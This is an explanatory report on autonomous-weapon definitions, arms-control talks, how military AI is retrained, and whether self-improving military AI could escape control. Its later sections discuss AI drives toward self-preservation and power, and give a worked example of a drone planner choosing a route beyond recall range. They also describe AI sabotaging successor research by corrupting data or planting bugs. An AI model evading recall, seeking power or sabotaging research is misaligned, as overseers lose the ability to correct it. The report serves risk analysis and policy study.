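# Arms control for autonomous weapons and the risk of self-improving military AI

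## What is an autonomous weapon, and what would it mean for one to modify itself?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone activates it, can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The simplest have been in service for decades. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships since 1980. It searches for a target, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all with no operator input. Newer weapons use artificial intelligence to find a wider range of targets. Russia fielded one such weapon, the V2U drone, in February 2025. It can reportedly pick out and attack targets even where jamming cuts its radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t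 Need an Overhaul* (2026).

The spread of AI in such weapons has raised the further question of whether a weapon that chooses its own targets could also rewrite its software or its limits until people could no longer direct it, and whether a treaty could prevent this. The answer depends largely on what counts as change. A drone that adjusts its image recognition in flight and an AI system that helps design its own successor both modify something, but by different mechanisms and in different places, so a rule written for one could easily fail to cover the other.

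### Arms control and the law of war

Arms control is when states agree to limit weapons. They may ban a type of weapon, cap its numbers, restrict its use or exchange information about it. At talks in Geneva on 31 August 2026, Bangladesh's delegate called this "a calculation of security" rather than an act of goodwill, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In this view, states give up a weapon when they expect to be safer without it.

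International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever the weapon. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions includes a duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. These duties bind states and people, not machines, so someone must be able to foresee roughly what a weapon will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, reads it as forbidding the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists this prohibition among the elements any agreement must keep. Users would find it harder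 to anticipate and limit the effects of a weapon that changes after launch.

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 that combines arms control with humanitarian law. It restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, through separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. They held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. On 4 September 2026, after three years' work on a single draft, the Group adopted a report with a set of elements for a possible future instrument. That November, the CCW's review conference could not agree on a mandate to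 negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

### The definition of September 2026

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still stated that international forums had no agreed definition of these weapons. Paragraph 25 of the Group's report now supplies one, although the Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called it a working characterization and the parties remain free to revise it. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, quotes its central sentence in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That sentence describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other technology "operating together". The system must be "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as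 the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

People still do part of the work of choosing targets. Sari explains that, on the usual understanding, operators give the weapon a target profile, such as vehicles of a certain shape and heat signature, and the weapon compares its sensor data with that profile. Under paragraph 25, a weapon still meets the definition if a human sets only the profile or the category. A weapon falls outside the definition if it attacks only a specific target or group of targets that people have picked out. "Fire-and-forget" missiles are the usual example.

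The US Department of Defense draws a similar line in its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if operators can watch it and halt an attack. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms. In June 2026 the White House ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days.

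The word "group" is hard to apply in both definitions. Just Security describes a swarm of drones that a brigade launches at a particular tank formation, which scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks across the area, it is hard to say that a person selected them. Ireland raised a similar concern in Geneva, saying that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair answered that a specific group means one that the personnel planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets from which the system chooses. That settles the easy cases, but not whether a person selected the scattered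 tanks.

The phrase "is capable of" makes the UN wording broad. In den Bosch stated for the record that the phrase applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement, and that the Group had considered but not adopted proposals to classify systems by their design purpose or primary function. A weapon with the relevant capabilities is therefore covered even if its maker built it mainly for reconnaissance or an army always keeps a person in charge of it. A weapon with the lethal capability also remains covered when it only damages equipment.

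The American definition also contains a capability word, "can", so it differs less from the UN wording than it first appears to. But in Just Security's reading of the directive, a weapon is fully autonomous only if it is both able and authorized to act alone. The Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but operators make the final decision to attack. That makes them semi-autonomous in practice on Just Security's reading, while on the UN wording they seem to be autonomous weapons however operators use them. It is less clear how to classify a drone whose software withholds the attack until a person consents. The lock could be treated as part of the system, which then lacks the capability to act alone, or as a removable setting on a system that has it. The choice matters a good deal for self-modification, because software could also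 change a setting that a technician can easily change.

The definition is also broad in what it counts as part of a weapon system. The Group's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, referred to a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, but the final version has only "operating together". Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the old phrase excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary to it, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a remote program may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, and the new phrase could cover all of them. The chair maintained that the change did not affect the meaning. The US military's general definition of a weapons system, in NIST's *Weapons System* glossary entry, also begins with a combination of weapons and related equipment, but it includes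 only what the system requires for self-sufficiency. Paragraph 25 has no such limit in its central sentence, and without a clear boundary around the system, it is harder to tell whether the weapon changed itself or something else in the network changed it.

### Autonomy without learning, and learning without a weapon

Neither definition mentions learning. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, points out that autonomous weapons do not need AI, because a fixed sequence of preset actions can be enough. Phalanx shows how far such automation had come by 1980.

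Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. An image classifier, for instance, contains a large set of numbers, its parameters, which determine how it turns the pixels of a picture into a score such as "armoured vehicle, 0.93". During training, a program feeds the classifier pictures with known answers, measures the error in its scores and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, one step is

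θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for the slope of the error as the parameters vary, and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this step many thousands or millions of times. Developers then usually freeze the parameters and install the result. A frozen classifier still produces different scores for different pictures, and a drone that carries one may behave in ways nobody predicted, but the classifier itself is the same at the end of the flight as at the start.

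A weapon can be fully autonomous even if its software does not change in use, and a system that learns in use can be unarmed. For example, a program that marks vehicles in aerial footage might update its parameters each time an analyst corrects it, but it cannot fire at anything. Sari classifies programs that only inform human decisions as decision support, separate from weapons, which apply force. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover the footage program. Phalanx would likewise fall outside a ban on learning in use, because its software is fixed.

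### Five levels of change

Self-modification here means any change a system makes to its own software, learned parameters, goals or mission limits without a person approving it. Mission limits, also called mission parameters, are the limits people set on a weapon's target types, area of operation, duration and number of attacks. They are unrelated to the parameters of a classifier. This report distinguishes five levels, the first two of which involve no self-modification.

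| Level | What changes | What or who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed software | Nothing | Nobody |
| 2. Retraining between missions | Learned parameters and other software | Engineers, with a person's approval |
| 3. Learning in use | Learned parameters, during operations | The fielded system |
| 4. Changing goals or mission parameters | The aim, or the limits on targets, area, duration and attacks | The fielded system |
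| 5. Recursive self-improvement | The AI that does development work, and through it later weapons | AI in the development programme, with or without human approval |

One example is the loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that waits over an area until an operator or its own sensors locate a target, and then attacks. UNODA dates the first ones to the 1980s. Suppose an army launches ten of them, set to attack armoured vehicles inside a square ten kilometres on each side, for no more than forty minutes, with one strike each.

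With fixed software, each munition circles while its classifier scores whatever the camera picks up, and guidance software steers it into the first object that scores above a threshold. The munition may turn to follow a moving tank, or switch to terrain matching when jamming blocks satellite navigation. Both responses follow rules that people wrote and tested beforehand, so the munition adapts without modifying itself. But fixed software repeats its mistakes. If the enemy drapes tanks in a new kind of netting and the classifier scores them too low, neither these ten munitions nor the next ten will attack them.

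People ordinarily fix this by retraining the software between missions. Engineers collect the footage that the munitions transmitted, label the netted tanks, train new parameters and test the result, and someone with authority approves the new version for the next launch. The weapon may then behave very differently, but it has not modified itself, because people made the change and could have refused it. The Congressional Research Service explains that US policy requires new testing after changes of this kind. Approval means less when there is little time or testing behind it, and it is almost a formality when an officer accepts an automatic update every night without looking at the results.

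With learning in use, the munition updates its classifier on board during its forty minutes over the box. Nobody is labelling its images during the flight, so it needs another source of correct answers. One technique is to treat the classifier's most confident scores as correct and train on those. This can help it adjust to dust or poor light, but it can also entrench an error. If the classifier gives a high score to a farm tractor under a tarpaulin, training on that score will raise the score it gives the next one. A munition that explodes destroys its new parameters, so the effect stays small unless the ten share their updates by radio or the drone is reusable. If they do share updates, one munition's error can spread to all ten within a single flight, and the software choosing targets is no longer the software that testers examined before launch.

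At the next level, the munition changes its goals or its mission parameters. For example, if the search box is still empty after thirty-five minutes and the battery has charge left, the planning software might extend the search five kilometres to the east or add supply trucks to the target list. A program with frozen parameters, which cannot learn, can still do this if its designers let it write to the file that holds the mission limits. Moving to a second box when the first is empty does not count if the order included both, because the munition is then following instructions that a person approved. An order to "extend the search as necessary" is harder to classify, because a person approved extending the search but not the specific extension.

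Learning in use can also change the mission parameters indirectly. An order may permit attacks on armoured vehicles only, but in practice the classifier determines what counts as an armoured vehicle. If its parameters drift far enough to include tractors, the set of permitted targets has grown even though the order has not changed. The December 2025 *Rolling text* appears to address this possibility, since its clause on systems that significantly modify their own mission parameters expressly includes modification "through real-time machine learning".

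Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then does the same work better. A munition cannot carry out this process by itself. Its small onboard processor can run a classifier and perhaps adjust one, but it cannot design a new model, generate training data on a large scale or test the result against alternatives. Sari similarly notes, in discussing targeting, that a deployed weapon has far less processing capacity than a headquarters. The more fundamental obstacle is that a better tank classifier is not better at building classifiers, so improving it does not speed up the next improvement. Recursive self-improvement therefore requires improvement in the AI that does the development work, which includes writing training code, simulating battles, proposing designs and judging which of them to keep. That AI belongs to the programme that builds the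 munition and runs in data centres and laboratories that may be far from any front. People might approve every new version it produces, in which case there is recursive self-improvement without self-modification in the strict sense, or they might approve only the final weapon.

Such a programme could produce munitions with completely fixed software. Each would look like a level 1 weapon on examination, and a rule against learning in use would not apply to it. The programme and the weapon are less separate where software at headquarters selects targets for many weapons and developers update it continuously. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating that targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring a frequently changing part of the network within the definition but still leave out the AI that writes the updates.

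## How far do military systems change themselves today?

Almost all documented change in military AI comes from retraining between missions (level 2 of the five). In the fastest cases, the training step now takes minutes. We have found no reliable report of a fielded weapon that learns in use (level 3), although several companies and armed forces are trying to develop one.

### How battlefield footage retrains targeting models

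Ukraine's retraining cycle is the best documented. Its drones send video to DELTA, a battle-management system that shows commanders enemy positions on a digital map. A defence ministry team called Avengers turns frames from this video into training examples. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that volunteers and private companies help to label the objects in each frame, following common rules on matters such as resolution and season. It also reported that the team keeps a separate set of images for testing, in which a tank may have a different colour, stand in a bush or sit under an anti-drone net. These images are not in the training data, so a model cannot do well on them by memorising answers.

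A drone maker can ask for footage that resembles what its own product will see, such as footage shot from the same altitude with a similar camera. It then trains a small model for that purpose, because the Avengers team found that several specialised models analyse drone footage more accurately than one large one. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers send their training code to a secure platform and the training takes place there, so they never take the footage away.

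This platform, Avengers Labs, holds more than 5 million labelled frames. In September 2026 Britain became the first foreign government to gain access, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting. Russian state media report that Russia's defence ministry has built a similar platform, which gives drone developers combat data for training, and that more than 40 organisations have joined (Sputnik, *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI*, 2026).

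Ukraine's Ministry of Defence states in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that a detection system trained on the Avengers data finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, across more than 100,000 video streams a month. It gives no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge from this figure how safely such a model could choose targets alone. The ministry also describes two common uses of AI on board drones. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself through the last stretch. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which comes close to the definition of an autonomous weapon. Neither use requires the drone to learn in flight.

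The length of the cycle depends mostly on how long it takes to gather and label examples. CSIS found that the developers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone. They then train the system on the recordings and upgrade every station remotely. For defence products in general, CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* reports that the innovation cycle at the front takes months, or sometimes weeks.

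It is less clear who approves an update. A cabinet resolution of March 2026 sets out which companies may join Avengers Labs, and excludes those with owners or business in Russia. But the ministry's description of the platform does not name anyone who must approve a retrained model before drones carry it. People start the training, but it is not known how carefully anyone checks the result or whether that person could delay a launch.

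### Faster updates for ships and aircraft

Aegis, the combat system that US Navy ships use to track and shoot down aircraft and missiles, is the closest thing to a fielded weapon that learns. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, writes in *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) that Aegis "learns from every mission", but the process it describes is retraining by people. The Navy sends mission data ashore to the company's AI centre, where specialists use it to update the files of learned parameters, or "weights", that help the radar tell real threats from other tracks. This work took weeks by hand and now takes hours.

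New weights can be deployed quickly partly because the rest of the software stays the same. A full Aegis update needs extensive certification, and Naval Technology reports that such updates are released about every six months. New weights run on a version that the Navy has already certified, and automated tests check them. Houthi drone and missile attacks on ships in the Red Sea made the need for speed obvious. Naval forces there used a feedback loop 55 times in 15 months to make quick updates, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). That count seems to include changes to tactics as well as software, so it is not a count of retrained models.

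In a test with the F-35 fighter, Lockheed Martin shortened the training step further. An onboard model identified radar and other signals and displayed its results to the pilot alongside those of the existing system. After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label the unfamiliar signals, retrained the model "within minutes" and loaded it for the next flight. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, points out that nobody has disclosed how long the whole cycle took, including moving the data off the aircraft and the new model back on.

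Data can be a tighter limit than training time. US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the chief technology officer of the Navy's surface forces told Lawfare that they capture only "minuscule percentages" of it, too little to train a model.

In other recent tests, aircraft changed their behaviour in flight without any reported learning. In July 2026 L3Harris (2026), an American defence company, announced that test drones had detected, analysed and responded to electronic threats without human intervention. Fixed software (level 1) can adapt in this way. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes an April 2026 flight in which Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched between three companies' autonomy programs, all of which people had written beforehand.

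### The missing case of learning in use

People who build or study these systems still describe learning during use as a future capability. Justin Neroda, a vice president at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, told Janes that training at the "tactical edge", meaning on equipment with the fighting units, was "relatively non-existent", though he expected it to spread. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that Russian and Ukrainian drones could not adapt to battlefield conditions without people to fine-tune them. Trevithick calls an aircraft that updates its own capabilities mid-mission a "holy grail" of electronic warfare, the contest to use radio and radar signals and deny them to the enemy. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* likewise describes such updating as a capability that the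 US Air Force is moving towards.

Secrecy weakens this evidence, since a country that had such a weapon might well hide it. A few projects also come close to producing one. Lockheed Martin and the Navy want to process Aegis data aboard the ship, which the company expects would bring learning to "almost realtime". This would be very fast retraining if an officer still had to approve each new set of weights, but Aegis would become a weapon that learns in use if the ship's computers could install them without approval. A single software setting might determine whether approval is required.

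The Swedish company Scaleout and the French company AI Verse announced a partnership in 2026 to keep improving drone-recognition models in the field. They plan to use federated learning, in which each site trains on its own footage and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Defence Blog's article reports a partnership between two suppliers, though its headline, *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, suggests a finished weapon.

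The public record does not show that fielded weapons change their own software, yet some writers treat this as a present fact. GIGA, a German research institute, states that machine-learning systems "evolve unpredictably during deployment". If "evolve" means that the software changes itself, the statement may confuse self-modification with drift. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) defines drift as performance that degrades over time after deployment. A frozen model can drift because the world around it changes. Leaves fall, or the enemy repaints its trucks, and the same parameters produce more errors than they did in testing. This may surprise users as much as if the weapon had rewritten itself, but a ban on self-modification would not help. Users need to retrain the model or stop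 using it.

No report has turned up, either, of a fielded weapon that changes its own goals or mission parameters (level 4).

### Why engineers freeze deployed models

One reason is that a network can lose old skills as it learns new ones, which computer scientists call catastrophic forgetting. Training on new examples changes the same parameters that store what the network learned earlier. If a drone spends an hour over snow and trains only on those images, the training won't correct changes that make it worse at recognising tanks in a forest. Its forest performance may then fall without any sign during the flight. Engineers in a data centre can guard against this by mixing old examples with the new ones and testing the model on both, but a small drone may have neither the old images nor anyone to check the test results.

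Learning in use would also let the enemy supply some of the training data. Fixed models can already be deceived. In a 2017 experiment, researchers put stickers on stop signs and fooled a model that recognised them, but the stickers did not change the model itself. If a weapon trains on data it collects in use, an enemy could show it decoys designed to shift its parameters, and the damage would last after the decoys had gone. If drones share updates, one captured or deceived drone can corrupt the others. Engineers do not regard the problem as solved. In May 2026 the IEEE Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society (2026) invited them to develop federated learning for drones that could withstand poisoned data and malicious updates.

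Ordinary tests examine a finished model, and their results apply only while the model stays the same. Karen Haigh, an American engineer who has worked on AI for electronic warfare at several defence companies, argues that testers of a learning system must examine the learning process instead. In *Cognitive RF Systems*, Haigh (2026) lists what they would have to measure, including how fast the system learns, how much data it needs and how well it copes with surprises. This is much harder than testing one model, because testers would need some assurance about every model that the process might produce from data that nobody has yet seen, including data that an enemy has chosen.

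### Why armed forces want faster adaptation

Haigh is nonetheless among the strongest advocates of learning after deployment. Her case rests on electronic warfare, where surprise is normal. A radar can switch to a mode that its owner has kept secret for wartime, and the first time anyone observes it may be during an attack. Haigh warns that such rare modes "may be lethal before we have multiple observations". The F-35 identifies signals by comparing them with a stored library. A US Air Force commander recalled that, on patrols near Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the jet failed to identify an SA-20 air-defence system that he knew was there, possibly because its radar was operating in such a mode. The aircraft flagged the signal, and personnel then updated the data and loaded it back into the jet, but there may be no time for that in a battle.

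Her proposed design limits how much the system can change. Engineers train a deep network before the mission and freeze it. In flight, the system retrains only the last layer, which turns the features the network has extracted into a final answer. This lets the system add a new radar signal to its categories quickly, from very little data. Keeping most of the parameters fixed should also reduce forgetting, though a wrong label can still do harm. In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), Haigh describes the aim as a system that detects when a jamming technique has failed and does "something else next time".

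The case for learning in use is weaker for attacks on ground targets. The usual arguments for more autonomy are jamming and lost communications. CSIS reports that drones able to navigate by themselves hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones that depend on an operator and a radio link. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, calls communications-denied environments the strongest operational case for taking people out of the immediate loop. But a drone with fixed software can keep flying when its link fails. Learning in use helps only when the target looks different from anything in the training data, as it may if the enemy uses new decoys or camouflage. CSIS found that target-recognition models need continuous updates for this reason. An army that can retrain its models overnight gets most of the benefit of learning in use, unless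 the enemy changes its methods faster than that or the drone stays out for days without contact.

### What a drone's own computer could learn

A rough calculation shows how much learning would fit on board. Assume a computer that performs an effective 10¹³ operations per second and a small network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to score one image. Training on an image costs about three times as much as scoring it, because the program must also work out how the error varies with each parameter. One pass over 10,000 images therefore takes

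10,000 × (3 × 10¹⁰) ÷ 10¹³ = 30 seconds.

These inputs are realistic for a well-equipped drone. CSIS reports that the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that Quantum Systems supplies to Ukraine, carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. Nvidia advertises this family of computers at roughly 20 to 275 trillion operations per second. Those are peak figures for low-precision arithmetic, which suits running a model better than training one, and real programs reach only part of the peak. An effective 10 trillion (10¹³) is therefore plausible for the most powerful versions but too high for the smallest, which might need a few minutes for each pass.

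The loitering munition in the earlier example could make dozens of passes during its forty minutes in the air. It could keep searching at the same time, because scoring thirty frames a second would use only about 3% of the assumed computing speed. Computing power is not the main obstacle to small updates in flight. Correct labels are harder to get, and Ukraine gets them from many people working on the ground. Computing power is more of an obstacle for a large radar. Lockheed Martin expects to need a special set of processors to handle Aegis data on board a ship.

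No such computer could come close to building a much more capable AI. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced general-purpose models, takes on the order of 10²⁶ operations. At 10¹³ operations per second, that would take more than 300,000 years. Ten thousand drones that shared the work perfectly over radio would still need about 32 years. A drone's memory also could not hold the training data or a model of that size. Large gains have to come from a data centre and would reach the weapon as an update.

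### How far AI now does AI research

In those data centres, AI already does part of the work of building better AI, which is the start of recursive self-improvement (level 5). In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

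In an interview the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His account is hard to reconcile fully with the earlier one. The 88% measures how often people took part, and a one-line instruction presumably counts as much as a day of rewriting, so AI may do far more of the work than the figure suggests. But a steady index is a better guide to the pace of progress than an executive's description of its causes. On this evidence, AI contributes substantially to its own development at Google DeepMind, people are still involved in most of it, and the company's measurements don't yet show a clear acceleration.

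Armed forces already use models from the frontier labs. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites press reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude in its January 2026 raid in Venezuela and in the war with Iran. In Iran, Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone footage. The system proposes targets, and people decide whether to strike. The group says that this allowed a rate of strikes that human planners could not have sustained alone, that targeting errors were documented, and that it is unclear whether analysts had the capacity to assess the system's recommendations. China's armed forces had demonstrated their own language model, ChatBIT, by 2024, according to a survey of military AI by Simmons-Edler and colleagues.

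All of these uses are in planning and targeting. No known public account describes a military programme in which AI designs its own successors, or a frontier model that rewrites a weapon's software without approval. But even without such a programme, a defence ministry can benefit from recursive self-improvement by buying a better general-purpose model that a commercial lab has used AI to build. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that the gap between civilian and military uses of AI is unusually small.

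## Could a self-improving weapon escape its makers' purposes?

The fear is that a military AI able to improve itself will stop serving the people who built it, and that they will no longer be able to correct it. No known system has done this, so the case for the danger is an argument about what such a system would probably do. It has five premises:

1. The system pursues goals, choosing actions by how well they bring about some outcome.
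2. Improving itself and gaining power would serve almost any goal.
3. Its goals differ from what its makers intended.
4. It gains the means to resist people who try to correct it or switch it off.
5. The harm that follows reaches humanity as a whole.

All five premises have to hold, so modest doubts about each make the conclusion much less likely. Someone who gave each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about 59%. At 50% each, the figure is about 3%. A "goal" here means an outcome that a system's choices reliably steer towards, and doesn't imply that the system has feelings.

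### From chess robots to military AI

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the classic version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He described several "drives" that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, explains them using the example of a chess-playing robot. He chose this example in reply to the roboticist Ron Arkin, who had spoken about the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines.

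Suppose a chess robot's only goal is to win games. It can't win while it is off, so a plan that keeps it running scores higher than one that lets somebody unplug it. Extra computers would let it search more moves, and a better algorithm would improve every later game. The robot would also have reason to protect its goal, because it would win fewer chess games if somebody changed that goal to include checkers. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, adds that such systems would keep their data in several places, since damage is usually local.

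Omohundro draws on economics to explain why we should expect an AI to pursue a goal so single-mindedly. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles until its money runs out. A system that could inspect and rewrite its own design would have reason to remove such inconsistencies, and would end up acting as if it maximised a single score, which economists call a utility function.

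The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) later restated the argument as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable AI need not have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals.

Turchin and Denkenberger apply this reasoning to war in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. They start from an AI whose goals have no limit in space or time. Its owners could switch it off, states could attack it, and other laboratories could build rivals with different goals. They conclude that the AI would need the means to defeat all three, even if its final goal were benevolent. They define militarisation as acquiring instruments that can kill opponents or change their will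 without negotiation, which includes hacking and blackmail as well as bombs.

Turchin and Denkenberger also argue that such an AI would develop faster in a defence setting. An AI that rebelled early would have to escape and rebuild itself at the same time. These tasks conflict because escaping is easier for a small program that attends to its surroundings, while self-improvement takes a large program and long periods of internal work. An AI whose owners want it to gain power does not need to escape, and its owners can restart it if it stalls. Turchin and Denkenberger expect those owners to be military, and they expect this to worsen the AI's values. A system that is better at violence than at negotiation will tend to choose violence, and may go on arming against possible enemies indefinitely.

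The claim about speed doesn't fit present conditions well. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that armed forces have rarely paid for fundamental research and that companies lead in AI, which is still true. But they argue that governments can take over civilian work once its military value is clear, as happened with the atomic bomb. Their claim about values rests on analogies, such as the Soviet Union's spending on arms at the expense of its workers, rather than on experiments with AI. It is still reasonable to expect a system to learn what its training rewards, and a military may reward it for destroying things.

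There is also a tension in the account, because an AI that helps its owners get the domination they want has not escaped anyone's purposes. Turchin and Denkenberger accept this and conclude that a perfectly obedient AI could still lead to catastrophe in the hands of such owners.

### A target recogniser has no plan to survive

The most direct objection is that real weapons contain nothing like Omohundro's robot. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers gave it. A chess program compares chess moves, and stopping someone from unplugging it is not a chess move. More computing power will therefore improve its chess but never produce a plan to prevent the unplugging.

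This is true of the classifier in a loitering munition. It turns a picture into a score, and none of its possible outputs would resist a recall order. Further training, even in flight, changes the scores but adds no new kind of action. Turchin and Denkenberger concede this, since they set aside robots that run on narrow AI and suggest that autonomous weapons may be the safest part of military AI.

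The obvious reply is that designers can widen the search space. Suppose planning software chooses a route for a drone armed with several missiles, and scores each route only by the number of targets it expects to destroy. On a route within radio range, a completed mission would destroy two targets, but there is a 30% chance that the commander will recall the drone before it attacks. A longer route behind hills would destroy 1.8 targets on average, and no recall order could reach the drone there. The scores are

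radio route: 0.7 × 2 = 1.4
hill route: 1.8

and the software picks the hills. It has no wish to survive and has modified nothing. It avoids correction because its designers let it predict recalls and forgot to give obedience any value. They could forbid routes outside radio range, or count a recall as a success, though full marks for a recall might then favour routes that provoke one. In a planner this small, testers would probably notice the problem. They would have more trouble with a general-purpose agent, which can write code, send messages and use other software, because nobody can list all its possible actions in advance.

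The premise about goals therefore fails for most weapons in service but is plausible for the larger AI systems that plan operations or write software. For those systems, *AI prediction case study 5* distinguishes a weak reading of Omohundro, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, from a strong one, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in his paper for the weak reading.

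### Would an AI risk building its own successor?

Even an AI with goals might have reason not to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib (2024) argues that if people should fear a more capable AI whose goals they cannot guarantee, then so should an AI that is considering whether to build one.

Salib, a law professor, imagines an AI that makes paper clips and could build a stronger successor. If its objective credits each system only for the clips it makes itself, copying that objective into the successor might only create a rival. Giving both systems a shared objective does not solve the problem either, because training does not reliably instil the objective the trainer uses. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, and the AI learned to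 value the keys themselves. When the researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although the extra ones were useless. The paper-clip AI would face the same risk in training its successor, and it could not simply copy its learned goals across, because they are scattered over billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to read.

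Whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger in doing so, and guaranteeing a successor's goals. If it can guarantee a successor's goals before it can both improve AI and see the danger, it has no reason to pause. Salib thinks an AI is much more likely to recognise the danger first, then learn to improve AI, and only then learn to guarantee goals. His reason is that most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved the problem of guaranteeing goals. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would hold back until it could guarantee its successor's goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability if AIs could influence it.

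This is a good argument against assuming that any system with goals will automatically improve itself. Omohundro also warned that a system which subtly changed its goals might act badly, by its present standards, forever after. But he expected such systems to go ahead with self-improvement after studying themselves carefully. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect an AI to face the problem of control with each new generation and to look for a solution. None of them can determine by reasoning alone how long that search would take.

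Salib's argument offers limited reassurance about military AI because it applies to an AI that decides for itself whether to build a successor. Salib excludes the case in which people use AI as a tool to improve AI, which is how AI is improved today. AI already does part of the work, but companies decide to build the next model. A defence ministry that wanted a better system would also make that decision itself, and Salib accepts that arms races push people to continue despite the risk. The argument also doesn't apply to systems that learn while in use. A drone that updates its classifier has no representation of its own goals, so it cannot hold back from an update to protect them.

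A military AI that hesitated to improve itself could still defeat its makers' purposes by preventing them from building stronger models. Salib suggests that AIs might do this by corrupting research data, planting bugs or damaging hardware.

### From useful power to seized power

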